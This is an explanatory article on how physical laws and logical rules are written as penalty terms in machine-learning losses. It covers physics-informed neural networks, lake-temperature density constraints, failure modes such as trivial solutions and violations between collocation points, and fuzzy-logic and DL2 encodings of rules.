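# Penalty terms that encode physical and logical knowledge in machine learning

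## What a penalty term is and how it carries knowledge

Most machine learning starts from examples. A program receives pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and it adjusts a flexible formula, the model, until the formula reproduces the outputs. The people who build the model often know something more about the problem. A lake scientist knows that deep water is at least as dense as the water above it, and an engineer knows the equation for how heat spreads through a metal plate. A penalty term brings such knowledge into training as a quantity that equals zero when the model's outputs obey a stated law or rule and grows as they depart from it. Training tries to reduce both this penalty and the errors on the examples.

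The practice has many names, including "physics-guided neural networks" and "semantic-based regularization". Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) proposed the title of their paper, *Informed Machine Learning*, as an umbrella term for any method that learns from both data and knowledge that exists separately from the data.

### Training as minimising a loss

A model is a function f(x; w). It takes an input x, and its output also depends on a set of adjustable numbers w, the parameters. Training means searching for parameter values that make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. For predicting quantities, the usual loss is the average squared error over n examples:

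data-fit term = (1/n) × Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the measured output, or label, for the input xᵢ. The search normally uses gradient descent. At each step, the program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

Gradient descent responds to nothing except the loss. So a builder who wants it to respond to a physical law can add the law to the loss:

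total loss = data-fit term + λ × penalty term

Suppose a model predicts that the water in a lake has a density of 998.2 kg/m³ at 5 metres and 998.0 at 10 metres, although density should not decrease with depth. A suitable penalty is the amount by which the shallow prediction exceeds the deep one, here 0.2, or zero if it is not larger. Gradient descent on this term lowers the shallow prediction and raises the deep one until the order is right, after which the term has no effect. The weight λ sets how heavily a violation counts relative to a misfit to the data. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty, while a very large λ leaves the data with little influence.

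A small example shows the trade-off between fitting the data and satisfying the penalty. Let the model be a straight line, g(x) = a + bx, and suppose the true function is known to be odd, meaning that its value at −x is minus its value at x. There are two noisy measurements, 3 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 2. Fitting the data alone gives a = 1 and b = 2, a line that passes through both points but is not odd. One natural penalty is (g(x) + g(−x))², which for this model equals 4a² at every x. Minimising the mean squared error plus λ times this penalty gives a = 1/(1 + 40λ). The intercept a falls to 0.5 at λ = 0.025 and to about 0.024 at λ = 1, but no finite λ makes it exactly zero. At λ = 1 the slope b has risen to about 2.59, which keeps the line near the measurements.

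A soft constraint is a requirement that a penalty term encourages but the trained model may still violate. A hard constraint is one that the model satisfies by construction, whatever its parameters. Deleting a from the formula, so that g(x) = bx, makes oddness a hard constraint because every value of b gives an odd function. The best fit is then b = 2.6.

### Generic regularisers and statements of fact

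Penalty terms were added to losses long before they were used to encode laws of nature. The classic one is a regulariser, which discourages complicated models in general. A model with many parameters can overfit, that is, follow the noise in its examples and then predict badly on new cases. In a tutorial with 60 noisy data points, *Fundamentals of Regression* (Mendez, 2024) fitted polynomials of degree 3 and degree 10 and tested each on points held out of the fitting. The average squared error was 0.33 for the degree-3 polynomial and 0.46 for the degree-10 one. Ridge regression, the best-known remedy, adds a constant times the sum of the squared parameters to the data-fit term, which pushes the parameters towards smaller values.

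Ridge uses no information about the problem at hand, as the straight line shows. With a ridge constant of 1, the fit moves from a = 1, b = 2 to about a = 0.89, b = 1.47. This shrinks the slope b, which was roughly right, and leaves most of the intercept a, which should be zero. The oddness penalty leaves b free and acts only on a, which the builder knows is wrong. Von Rueden and colleagues give a formula for the total loss that has separately weighted terms for the labels, the regulariser R(f) and the knowledge. The regulariser expresses a preference about the model itself, while the knowledge term encodes a claim about the model's outputs, which can be false.

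The knowledge term in that formula depends on the inputs and the model's outputs, but not on the labels. This is useful largely because labels usually come from measurements, which are expensive in the sciences, while checking whether a prediction obeys a law takes only computation. The builder can therefore check the law at thousands of chosen inputs, called collocation points, where nobody has measured anything. In the lake example, the penalty needs no readings at 5 or 10 metres.

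Mendez also notes that adding a penalty term requires only minor changes to how neural networks are trained, provided that it is easy to compute how the penalty changes with the parameters. The network, the optimiser and the rest of the code can stay the same, with the penalty added to the loss.

Builders can also put knowledge into the architecture. A convolutional network, the common design for images, applies the same small filter at every position, so it does not have to learn to recognise the same shape separately in each place. They can put knowledge into the training data by adding simulated cases or rotated copies of images, or into the input features, for instance by feeding a fluid model dimensionless numbers that already respect the scaling laws of the flow. They can also use it after training to reject impossible predictions. Watson, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning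 with Physics Knowledge for Prediction*, sort the field in a similar way and add learning from related datasets as a further source of physics knowledge. These categories overlap. According to *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks* (2022), training on labels generated from domain knowledge is a special case of a knowledge term in the loss, and Todd Leen found a correspondence between enlarging the training set with transformed examples and adding a regulariser.

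### The penalty as a prior belief

The sum has a statistical interpretation that gives λ a meaning. Suppose each measurement equals the true value plus random Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise of width σ. Then the probability of the observed data, given a model, falls off exponentially with the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ². The model that makes the data most probable is therefore the one with the smallest squared error, and Mendez shows that the usual data-fit term comes from this result.

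Bayesian statistics adds a prior, a statement of how plausible each model was before the data arrived. Let R stand for a squared violation of the law, like the oddness penalty above, and suppose the builder believes that violations have a typical size τ. The plausibility of a model then falls off exponentially with R/(2τ²). Multiplying the two probabilities means adding the two exponents, and after rescaling, the most probable model is the one that minimises

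data-fit term + (σ²/(nτ²)) × R

So λ corresponds to σ²/(nτ²), which measures how strong the builder's belief is relative to the evidence. It rises with a firmer belief (smaller τ) or noisier data, and falls with more data. For the straight line with its two measurements, λ = 1 means believing that g(x) + g(−x) typically differs from zero by about 0.7 times the measurement noise. Ridge regression can be interpreted the same way, with the vaguer belief that parameters are probably small.

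A hard constraint is the limiting case of complete certainty in a rule, and few rules are that certain. For example, the survey by von Rueden and colleagues includes the logic rule that an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird, but butterflies also fly and lay eggs. The penalty weight that gives the best predictions therefore depends on both the noise and how far the rule departs from the process behind the data.

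### From hints to physics-informed networks

Yaser Abu-Mostafa of the California Institute of Technology worked out most of this around 1990, under the name "hints". *A Method for Learning from Hints* (1992) defines a hint as any property that the unknown function has and that one can test other functions for. To turn a hint into an error, one chooses a way to generate test cases and a measure of disagreement that is zero when the model passes. For oddness, the measure is the squared sum used above. For a function that should never decrease, it is the squared drop between two inputs wherever the model's output falls, and zero elsewhere. Abu-Mostafa treated the training examples as one more hint and minimised a weighted sum of all the errors. The paper contains no experiment, but its two warnings have held up well. The first is that the choice of weights is "usually crucial to the quality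 of the solution". The second is that building a property directly into the model gives the full benefit of the hint, so the method is for cases where that is not possible.

Abu-Mostafa also separated two ways the method can fail. The hints may be poor, so that a model can satisfy them all and still be far from the true function. Or the algorithm may be poor, so that training never makes the hint errors small. The two are easy to confuse because both lead to bad predictions. Abu-Mostafa later applied hints to currency trading, where the data are extremely noisy. *Financial Applications of Learning from Hints* (1994) covers the dollar against four other currencies over 32 months. The review *Hints* (1995) calls the generated test cases "virtual examples" because they are used like data, though no one observed them.

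At about the same time, Simard, Victorri and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories and the University of Caen built a penalty for one kind of knowledge in *Tangent Prop*. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a slight rotation, so a digit recogniser's output should not change as the image turns. For each training image, they computed the direction in which the pixels move under a tiny rotation or shift, and they penalised any change in the network's output along that direction, measured as a derivative.

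The obvious alternative to the penalty was to add distorted copies of the images to the training set. Simard and colleagues compared the two approaches on a toy problem, learning a curve with three flat stretches. One network trained on nine points spread over the flat parts, and the other trained on three points plus a penalty on the slope at each. The network with the penalty settled after 1,300 passes through its data and the other after 8,000, an overall speed-up of about ten times. The networks were tiny, with one input, and both methods had carefully tuned settings, so this result is weak evidence about real images. Simard and colleagues also tested digit recognition, on a set of 480 images. Like Abu-Mostafa, they stressed the penalty's weight, calling it "tremendously important" because it sets the trade-off between the two errors.

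Differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change in time or space, came in through a separate line of work that Mendez traces to a 1992 paper by the chemical engineers Psichogios and Ungar. Dissanayake and Phan-Thien then represented the solution of a partial differential equation (a PDE, one involving several variables) by a neural network and solved the equation by minimisation over chosen points. Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, did the same but built the starting value into the candidate solution. For an equation whose solution must equal A at x = 0, they wrote the candidate as A + x × N(x), where N is the network. The second term vanishes at x = 0, so the starting value is correct whatever the network does. Training then minimised the squared residual, where the residual is the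 difference between the two sides of the equation when the candidate is substituted in. Ten evenly spaced points were enough for their one-variable problems. The starting value was thus a hard constraint, while the equation was a soft one. Since there were no measurements to fit, the squared residual was the entire loss.

The idea spread widely only two decades later. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis named the method in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (2017) and showed how little code it needs. Lagaris and colleagues had derived the formulas for their network's derivatives by hand, but by 2017 standard software could compute such derivatives automatically, so the residual of an equation took a few lines. The journal version, *Physics-informed neural networks* (2018), became the usual reference, and Mendez credits these three researchers with popularising the approach.

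Their first example was Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow whose solutions can develop very steep fronts. The network trained on 100 known values, all at the starting time or on the edges of the region, with a residual penalty at 10,000 collocation points inside it. After about a minute of training on one graphics card, its solution differed from the exact one by 0.067%.

Raissi and colleagues added the two terms together, which amounts to λ = 1. They also repeated the experiment with fewer collocation points, and the error did not fall steadily as points were added. With the same 100 known values, it was 27% at 4,000 points, 0.068% at 7,000 and 0.22% at 8,000. They acknowledged that training is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss. Their comparison starts at 2,000 collocation points, so it has no run without the penalty. That hardly matters for Burgers' equation,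 since a network with data only on the edges would have no information about the interior, but it matters a great deal when a model already has measurements throughout. Anyone adding such a term has to decide how to write the law or rule as a quantity that training can minimise, how heavily to weigh it against the data, and how to find out whether it improved the model.

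## Writing a physical law as a penalty

To turn a law into a penalty, the builder first moves everything in it to one side. An equality then reads G = 0, where G is the residual, and an inequality reads H ≤ 0. The builder computes a penalty from G or H at each collocation point, and the penalty term is the average over all of them. Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017), in *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, used G² for equalities and max(0, H) for inequalities. The expression max(0, H) equals H when H is positive and zero otherwise, and researchers call a penalty of this shape a hinge. The other common kinds of physical law are special cases:

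| Kind of law | Law | Penalty at one point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equality | G = 0 | G² |
| Inequality | H ≤ 0 | max(0, H) |
| Never decreasing | f′(x) ≥ 0 | max(0, −f′(x)) |
| Convex (curving upwards) | f″(x) ≥ 0 | max(0, −f″(x)) |
| Conservation | inflow − outflow = change in store | (inflow − outflow − change in store)² |
| Differential equation | du/dt = F(u) | (du/dt − F(u))² |

Here f′ is the slope of the model's output and f″ is the rate at which that slope changes.

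Squaring the residual stops surpluses and deficits from cancelling. A model that misses the law by +1 at one point and −1 at another has an average residual of zero but an average squared residual of 1. The absolute value |G| would also prevent this. In the straight-line example, the squared penalty shrank the intercept a, but no finite λ removed it. With the absolute value, 2|a|, the best fit has a = 1 − 10λ, which reaches zero at λ = 0.1 and stays there for every larger weight. This happens because the gradient of a squared penalty shrinks with the violation, whereas the gradient of an absolute value keeps the same size. However, the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where gradient descent tends to jump from one side to the other. The hinge has the same corner, and some builders square it as well, which leaves small violations.

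A conservation law is an equality in the form of a budget. If 50 cubic metres of water a second flow into a reservoir and 30 flow out, the store must grow by 72,000 cubic metres in an hour. A model that predicts growth of 60,000 has a residual of 12,000. *Physics Guided RNNs for Modeling Dynamical Systems* (2018) gives conservation of energy and mass as examples of laws that purely statistical models leave out. (In models of atoms and molecules, builders often put energy conservation and rotational symmetry into the architecture instead.)

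Many inequalities are just bounds. Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan (2021), in *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis*, predicted the porosity of 3D-printed plastic parts (the share of a part that is empty space) from the printer nozzle's temperature and speed. Porosity cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed its value before the molten filaments fuse. They added one hinge for each bound and tested on nine held-out parts. With only five training parts, the hinges cut a neural network's typical error from 0.027 to 0.017, though the standard deviation was 0.007 in both cases. With 20 training parts, the network did just as well without the hinges. A Gaussian process, a statistical model with far fewer parameters, gained almost nothing from the hinges.

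### Density and depth in a lake

The rule that water must not get less dense with depth is an inequality on density, but a lake model usually predicts temperature. Karpatne and colleagues connected the two with a standard formula for the density of water, ρ, at temperature Y in °C:

ρ = 1000 × (1 − (Y + 288.9414)(Y − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 (Y + 68.12963)))

Suppose a model predicts 20 °C at 1 metre and 21 °C at 2 metres. The formula gives densities of 998.23 and 998.02 kg/m³, so the shallower water is denser by about 0.21 kg/m³, and the hinge penalty for this pair of depths equals that difference. Gradient descent, using gradients computed through the formula, reduces the penalty by raising the predicted temperature at 1 metre and lowering the one at 2 metres.

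A penalty on temperatures that rise with depth would wrongly apply to accurate winter predictions, because water is densest near 4 °C and a frozen lake is therefore coldest at the top. A penalty on densities that fall with depth avoids this problem, but its strength varies with temperature. Density hardly changes near 4 °C, so water at 5 °C beneath water at 4 °C incurs a penalty of only 0.008 kg/m³, about 26 times smaller than the penalty for the same one-degree inversion at 20 °C.

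Karpatne and colleagues tried the penalty on Lake Mille Lacs in Minnesota, with 7,072 temperature readings, and Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, with 13,543. For each lake they trained on 3,000 readings from the beginning and end of the record and tested on the years in between, so that no test reading came from the day after a training reading. The network's inputs were eleven quantities, such as depth, wind speed and air temperature, along with the output of the General Lake Model, a physics simulator. They evaluated the penalty at every half metre of depth for every day from April 1980 to January 2016, about 300,000 points for Mille Lacs and 660,000 for Mendota.

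In Mille Lacs, the simulator alone had a typical error of 1.69 °C. A plain network, with neither the simulator's output nor the penalty, had an error of 1.18 °C, and a network with both had an error of 0.73 °C. The plain network broke the density rule on about 73% of days. Adding the simulator's output lowered the rate only to about 72%, and adding the penalty as well brought it close to zero. In Mendota, the errors were 2.77 °C for the simulator, 2.07 °C for the plain network, 1.93 °C with the simulator's output added and 1.79 °C with the penalty as well.

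For Lake Mendota, the full version improved on the plain network by 0.28 °C. Roughly half of that gain came from the penalty and the rest from using the simulator's output as an input. All the figures are averages over 50 training runs. The penalty did not improve accuracy at every training set size. In Mille Lacs it gave the lowest errors at 1,250 and 1,500 readings, but at 800 the network with the penalty was no more accurate than the one without it, although it still obeyed the density rule.

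The violation rates should be read with a little caution, because Karpatne and colleagues counted violations on the same grid they had used to train the penalty. Large violations between grid points are unlikely, given the half-metre steps and the small, smooth network, but the count could not have detected them. Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019) later built the physical constraint into the network itself, also for lakes, in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*.

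### Differential equations

A hot drink in a room at 20 °C cools in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room:

dT/dt = −k(T − 20), with k = 0.1 per minute

Moving every term of the law to one side gives the residual r = dT/dt + k(T − 20). Suppose the network predicts T = 60 °C and a slope of −3 °C per minute at a collocation point. With k = 0.1, the law requires a slope of −4, so r = −3 + 0.1 × 40 = 1 and the penalty is r² = 1. Training can remove the penalty by changing the predicted slope to −4, by lowering the predicted temperature to 50 °C, or by some of both.

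The slope comes from automatic differentiation. A network is a chain of additions, multiplications and simple functions, each with a known derivative. Software combines these derivatives by the chain rule to get the exact slope of the network's output at any chosen time, without comparing nearby predictions. It then uses the same procedure to find how the squared residual depends on the parameters. A network built from max(0, x) units is made of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The penalty then gives no useful information about the second-derivative term in an equation such as the one for heat flow through a plate, so these networks use smooth units such as tanh or sine instead.

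A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, takes a time and usually a position as input and returns the value of the solution there. Its loss has the form

loss = (1/N) Σ (T(tᵢ) − Tᵢ)² + λ × (1/M) Σ r(tⱼ)²

where the Tᵢ are N known values, often only the starting state and the values at the edges, and the tⱼ are M collocation points. Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, note that the collocation points can stay fixed or change at every pass through training.

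A formula with two parameters can stand in for the network and make the loss easy to follow. Let T(t) = 20 + a·e^(−bt). Substituting this into the equation gives

r = a(k − b)e^(−bt)

The residual is zero at all times if b = k, so the penalty determines how fast the drink cools but not how hot it was at the start. One reading of 90 °C at time zero supplies the starting temperature by setting a = 70. Networks have thousands of parameters instead of two, but the penalty still constrains how the solution changes over time, and the data still supply the starting point.

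### Estimating constants and hidden states

So far k has been known, but often it is what a scientist wants to find. The PINN needs only a small change to estimate it, which is to add k to the parameters that training adjusts. At the collocation point above, the derivative of the squared residual with respect to k is 2r(T − 20) = 2 × 1 × 40 = 80. This is positive, so gradient descent lowers k. If the curve stayed fixed, k would settle at 0.075, where −3 + 0.075 × 40 = 0. But the curve also changes during training, because it has to fit the readings. With readings of 90 °C at the start and 62.5 °C five minutes later, the only cooling curve through both points has k very close to 0.1. Finding an unknown cause or constant from observations is called an inverse problem.

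If the room's temperature were also unknown, we would need a third reading, because many combinations of k and room temperature would give curves through the same two points, all with zero loss.

dos Santos, dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Learning of Dose-Dependent Spectral Degradation in Metal-Organic Frameworks*, fitted an equation much like the cooling one to nine measurements. They exposed a porous crystal to an electron beam, which damages it, and recorded how its spectrum changed with the dose φ. For each of four parts of the spectrum they assumed dC/dφ = −k·C^p, where C stands for how intact that part still is, and made both k and p trainable. For the two parts that decayed fastest, k came out at 0.994 ± 0.003 and 0.990 ± 0.008, with the dose scaled to run from 0 to 1.

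These narrow error bars are the spread across five training runs on the same nine measurements, so they measure how repeatable the training is and do not include the effect of noise in the data. The loss also had a hinge that penalised any fit in which the 0.994 constant was smaller than the 0.990 one, so their order is no evidence about the crystal. Dos Santos and colleagues treat the two rates as practically equal. They also compared the PINN with ordinary curve fitting, and a single exponential was favoured in all four parts of the spectrum. They think the PINN's benefit is in extrapolation, since it fit the measured range no better than curve fitting did.

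Some inverse problems involve recovering a hidden state when all the constants are known. For example, instruments can detect the magnetic field of Earth's core only from outside. Sandnes, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in a One-Dimensional Magnetohydrodynamic Inverse Problem*, studied a simplified version of this problem on a line. They simulated the velocity and magnetic field of a conducting fluid in which waves enter at the left end, reflect off the right end and interact with the waves behind them. They gave the PINN the equations and readings of the magnetic field at the right end, but no information about the waves entering on the left. The velocity and the slope of the magnetic field are both zero at the right end. The researchers built the velocity condition into the network and added the slope condition as a penalty.

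With 820 readings and 32,768 collocation points for each of the two equations, the PINN reconstructed both fields along the whole line, with errors that were mostly orders of magnitude smaller than the fields. Getting the average error below about 10% took about 5 readings per wave crossing when the incoming wave had one frequency, and about 20 when it had three. The basic PINN failed however many readings it had, and the PINN succeeded only with several refinements to the network, the weights and the optimiser. The readings came from a simulation and had no noise, so the result is a best case.

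When Sandnes and colleagues deleted the term for the slope of the magnetic field, the reconstruction error grew by a factor of about two to four. Yet the data-fit term and the equation penalties ended up about as low as before, and three networks with different starting parameters and different collocation points produced nearly the same wrong solution. The remaining terms did not determine the solution, and Sandnes and colleagues noticed this only because they had the true fields from the simulation.

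### Trivial answers

In the formula r = a(k − b)e^(−bt), setting a = 0 also makes the residual zero. This describes a drink that stays at 20 °C. A drink that started at room temperature would behave this way, so the solution satisfies the law at all times and adding collocation points does not exclude it. Similarly, every uniform temperature satisfies the equation for steady-state heat conduction. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) gives an example in which a PINN trained mainly on the residual reduced it to nearly zero but still produced a temperature field far from the exact one.

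A penalty based on a physical law can train a network without labels. In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2016) trained a network to find the height of a thrown pillow in video frames. The network saw one frame at a time and never saw a correct height. For each run of five frames, they fitted the closest parabola with the curvature set by gravity, and the penalty was the distance between the network's heights and that parabola. On new images, the network's heights had a correlation of 90.1% with heights marked by hand, against 94.5% for a network trained on the hand-marked heights.

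This worked because a network that returns the same height for every frame breaks the law of free fall, which requires the heights to follow a parabola with a fixed curvature. Stewart and Ermon then tried a person walking across the frame at constant speed, whose positions should lie on a straight line over time. A constant position meets this constraint because it is motion at zero speed. They report that without a safeguard, the network always converged to this solution.

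They added two more terms as a safeguard. One rewarded the network for spreading its positions out. Because this reward alone would grow without limit, the other penalised positions outside the range 0 to 10. With both terms, the predicted positions had a correlation of 95.4% with the true ones. A network trained on labels reached only 80.5%, which they attribute to overfitting, as there were only 11 walks. The test was lenient for both networks because it used the second half of the same walks and, separately for each walk, rescaled and shifted the predictions to match the labels.

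A starting value does not always protect against trivial answers either. Rohrhofer and colleagues trained PINNs on a swinging pendulum from its equation of motion and its starting angle, using 100 networks for each setting. A pendulum can rest hanging down, and in principle it can balance exactly upright, and both constant answers have zero residual. With a start at 25° and a time span of 2.5 seconds, 98 of the small networks learned the right motion. Over 5 seconds, all 100 ended up at the hanging position instead. Larger networks still worked over 5 seconds, but only 49 succeeded over 7.5 seconds. With a start at 175°, almost upright, one of the 100 larger networks succeeded over 7.5 seconds, and 70 ended up at the upright position, where a real pendulum would not stay.

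Longer time spans are worse partly because the penalty is an average over collocation points. A network can match the starting angle, move quickly to a resting position and stay there with zero residual. Only the short transition adds to the penalty, and it contains a smaller share of the points when the time span is longer.

For some equations, a further penalty can exclude the false resting points. Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, penalised predictions that stay at an unstable resting point, where any small disturbance grows. A resting point of dx/dt = F(x) is unstable if F has a positive slope there. For example, F(x) = x − x³ is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Its slope, 1 − 3x², is 1 at x = 0 and −2 at the other two, so only 0 is unstable. The penalty is the positive part of the slope of F times a factor that is close to 1 only where the predicted dx/dt is close to zero.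 They phased it out halfway through training.

With this equation, ordinary training almost never succeeded in the settings Babic and colleagues tested, but with the extra penalty all ten runs succeeded in every setting. For 20 random starts, the success rate rose from 30% to 70% for one oscillator and from 0% to 100% for another. They chose settings in which ordinary PINNs struggle, so the gain on an average problem is likely to be smaller. For one starting point of a predator and prey model, no run succeeded with or without the penalty. The method also wouldn't help with the cooling drink, because its resting point, 20 °C, is stable.

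### Violations between the collocation points

A penalty acts only where the builder evaluates it. Suppose the collocation points for the cooling drink are at 1, 2, 3 minutes and so on. The curve T = 20 + 70e^(−20t) starts correctly at 90 °C but falls to within half a degree of room temperature in 15 seconds. Its residual is about 0.000003 °C per minute at the first collocation point and smaller at all the later ones. Both terms of the loss are practically zero, even though the curve is wrong for at least the first half hour. *Gen-PINNs* (2026) describes the same pattern in PINNs for partial differential equations, where a network matches the starting and boundary values and is constant nearly everywhere else.

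Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, argue that overfitting accounts for a well-known group of PINN failures on simple equations. They plotted the residual over the whole region and found that it was small at the collocation points but not between them, just as an overfitted model has low error on its training examples but not on new ones. Regularisation removed the failures, and a refinement of the method matched the best results on four standard test equations with up to 23 times fewer collocation points.

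Hinge penalties for inequalities have a further weakness, because they are flat wherever the rule holds. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, fitted 100 noisy points with a function that must never decrease. They deliberately made the task hard by generating the data from a function that slopes slightly downwards in the middle, which conflicts with the rule. They applied the hinge max(0, ε − f′(x)), with a tiny margin ε, at 200 points and checked the slope at 10,000. Only 2 of 100 runs were free of violations. The violations were small, affecting about 0.6% of the points, but they kept returning. Once the slope reaches ε, the hinge has no effect, so the data-fit term pulls the slope below zero again and the hinge corrects it only afterwards. In a separate task with no data-fit term, the hinge worked and the solution stayed stable, which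 supports this explanation.

Replacing the network with one built from sine functions, which can change quickly over short distances, brought the penalty to zero at the 200 points, but violations remained between them. All ten runs had violations.

Their remedy is to train a second network, s(x), alongside the first. Its output is always positive because its last step squares a number and adds ε. The hinge then gives way to a squared difference:

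½ × average of (f′(x) − s(x))²

The network s can match f′ where f′ is positive but not where it is negative, so the term pulls negative values of f′ up. Since s is small, it never matches f′ perfectly, and the remaining mismatch continues to constrain f′ even after the violations have gone. Wiedemann and colleagues also made s smooth, which discourages f′ from dipping below zero between collocation points.

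The slack method removed every measured violation in all 100 runs of the first experiment and all 10 runs with the sine network. It fit the data slightly worse than the hinge did, with an average error of 0.096 against 0.092 in the first experiment, and training took about 40% longer. A network that can only represent non-decreasing functions also had no violations and had a lower error, 0.085. With the sine network, the slack method had the lower error, 0.071 against 0.081 for the restricted network.

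The strongest case for the method comes from a problem with no good restricted network. Traders price options with a surface of implied volatilities, and if this surface violates certain inequalities on its derivatives, the prices permit arbitrage, a riskless profit. On 251 days of Nasdaq-100 option data, the hinge left violations at about 0.06% of the checked points, while the slack method left none and fitted the data better.

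The slack method does not prevent violations in general, even when the collocation points are redrawn during training. Wiedemann and colleagues fitted convex functions of several variables, drawing 10,000 new collocation points at every step. With two variables, the slack method had no violations in any of five runs, while the hinge had some in all five despite the redrawn points. The slack method had violations in two of the five runs with three variables and in all five with four or five variables, because a fixed number of points covers the space more thinly as variables are added. They recommend a restricted architecture wherever a suitable one exists, because checking many points does not prove that the constraint holds between them.

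### Terms in different units

The residual of the cooling equation was 1 °C per minute. In hours, the same curve has a slope of −180 °C per hour and k is 6 per hour, so the residual is −180 + 6 × 40 = 60 °C per hour. Its square is 3,600 instead of 1, which makes the penalty 3,600 times as large relative to the data-fit term, whose units have not changed. If the two terms are added without rescaling, the trade-off between them depends on the choice of time unit.

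Dividing each quantity by a typical size removes the problem. If the drink starts at 90 °C, it cools at first by 7 °C a minute, or 420 °C an hour. Dividing the residual of 1 °C a minute, or 60 °C an hour, by this initial rate gives 1/7 in either unit. Sandnes and colleagues did the same for their fluid by measuring time in wave crossings and length in multiples of the line's length.

For the lakes, the data-fit term was in squared degrees and the penalty in kilograms per cubic metre. Karpatne and colleagues set λ to the standard deviation of the squared temperature divided by the standard deviation of the density. With densities in grams per cubic centimetre, the penalty would be 1,000 times smaller and λ 1,000 times larger, so their product would stay the same. The formula cancels the units, but it does not determine how much the density rule ought to matter.

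The best penalty weight also depends on the form of the data-fit term. For the printed parts, Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan tested weights on held-out data and chose 50 for the Gaussian process and 0.01 for the neural network, although the hinge penalties were identical. The Gaussian process maximises a log-likelihood and the network minimises an error in porosity, and the two differ greatly in size. A weight that worked well in one paper is therefore little help to someone who uses a different data-fit term.

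When the terms differ in size, their sum is also a poor measure of progress. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) advises normalising the terms and monitoring each one separately, because a small total can hide a violated boundary condition or a spike in the residual. Sandnes and colleagues chose their best network by the geometric mean of the separate terms. Multiplying one term by a constant changes every network's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

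## Writing a logical rule as a penalty

A model can violate a physical law by a little or by a lot, but a logical rule such as "every raven is black" is either kept or broken. Suppose a classifier's outputs for an image are 0.6 for "raven" and 0.3 for "black". If we round these outputs to true and false, the image breaks the rule. Raising the output for "black" to 0.31 changes nothing, because 0.31 also rounds to false. A penalty that counts broken rules is therefore flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction.

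To get a gradient, the builder replaces the rule with a function that varies continuously with the network's outputs and agrees with ordinary logic when every output is 0 or 1. Many functions meet these conditions, and their gradients can change the same network in quite different ways.

### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic treats truth as a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so a classifier's outputs can serve directly as truth values. NOT a becomes 1 − a. The other connectives have several versions, of which these are the best known:

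| Connective | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a AND b | ab | min(a, b) | max(a + b − 1, 0) |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | max(a, b) | min(a + b, 1) |
| a IMPLIES b | 1 − a + ab | max(1 − a, b) | min(1 − a + b, 1) |

The implications in the table come from rewriting "a implies b" as "not a, or b". For the raven image, the truth value of "raven implies black" is 0.58 in the product version, 0.4 in Gödel's and 0.7 in Łukasiewicz's. The penalty is either 1 minus this truth value or the truth value's negative logarithm. Logicians more often use a different implication, which is fully true whenever b is at least as large as a. When b is smaller, this implication has truth value b/a in the product version and b in Gödel's. Łukasiewicz's formula is the same for both implications.

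Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compared these functions by their derivatives, which determine what training changes. In their example, an image shows two objects, and the rule is that any part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The classifier gives 0.9 to "the first object is a chair", 0.95 to "the second is part of the first", 0.5 to "the second is a cushion" and 0.1 to "the second is an armrest". With the product operators, the truth value of the rule for this pair is

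1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.615

The derivative is about 0.77 for the cushion output, 0.43 for the armrest output and −0.43 for the chair output. Training therefore mostly raises the classifier's confidence in "cushion", the label a person would probably choose too.

Gödel's and Łukasiewicz's versions do worse than the product on rules that cover many objects. "Every raven is black" is a long AND with one part per object. Gödel's minimum sends the entire gradient to the object that breaks the rule most, which might be a real exception, such as a raven covered in red paint. Łukasiewicz's AND of n parts is zero and flat for all but one in n! of the possible input combinations, so with five parts it has a gradient for under 1% of them. The product has a gradient nearly everywhere, and its logarithm turns the long AND into a sum of logarithms. That sum has the same form as cross-entropy,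 the usual data-fit term for classifiers.

### DL2

Some rules concern quantities that are not truth values, for example that a picture of a car should get a higher score for "truck" than for "dog". Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, start from comparisons between numbers and measure how far each one is from holding:

| Rule | DL2 penalty |
| --- | --- |
| s ≤ t | max(s − t, 0) |
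| s = t | the absolute difference between s and t |
| A AND B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| A OR B | penalty of A × penalty of B |

The comparison s ≤ t becomes the hinge penalty max(0, s − t). AND becomes a sum of penalties, which is zero only if both are zero, and OR becomes a product, which is zero if either one is. Fischer and colleagues remove NOT before translating, for instance by rewriting "not (s ≤ t)" as "t < s", and prove that the penalty is zero exactly when the rule holds.

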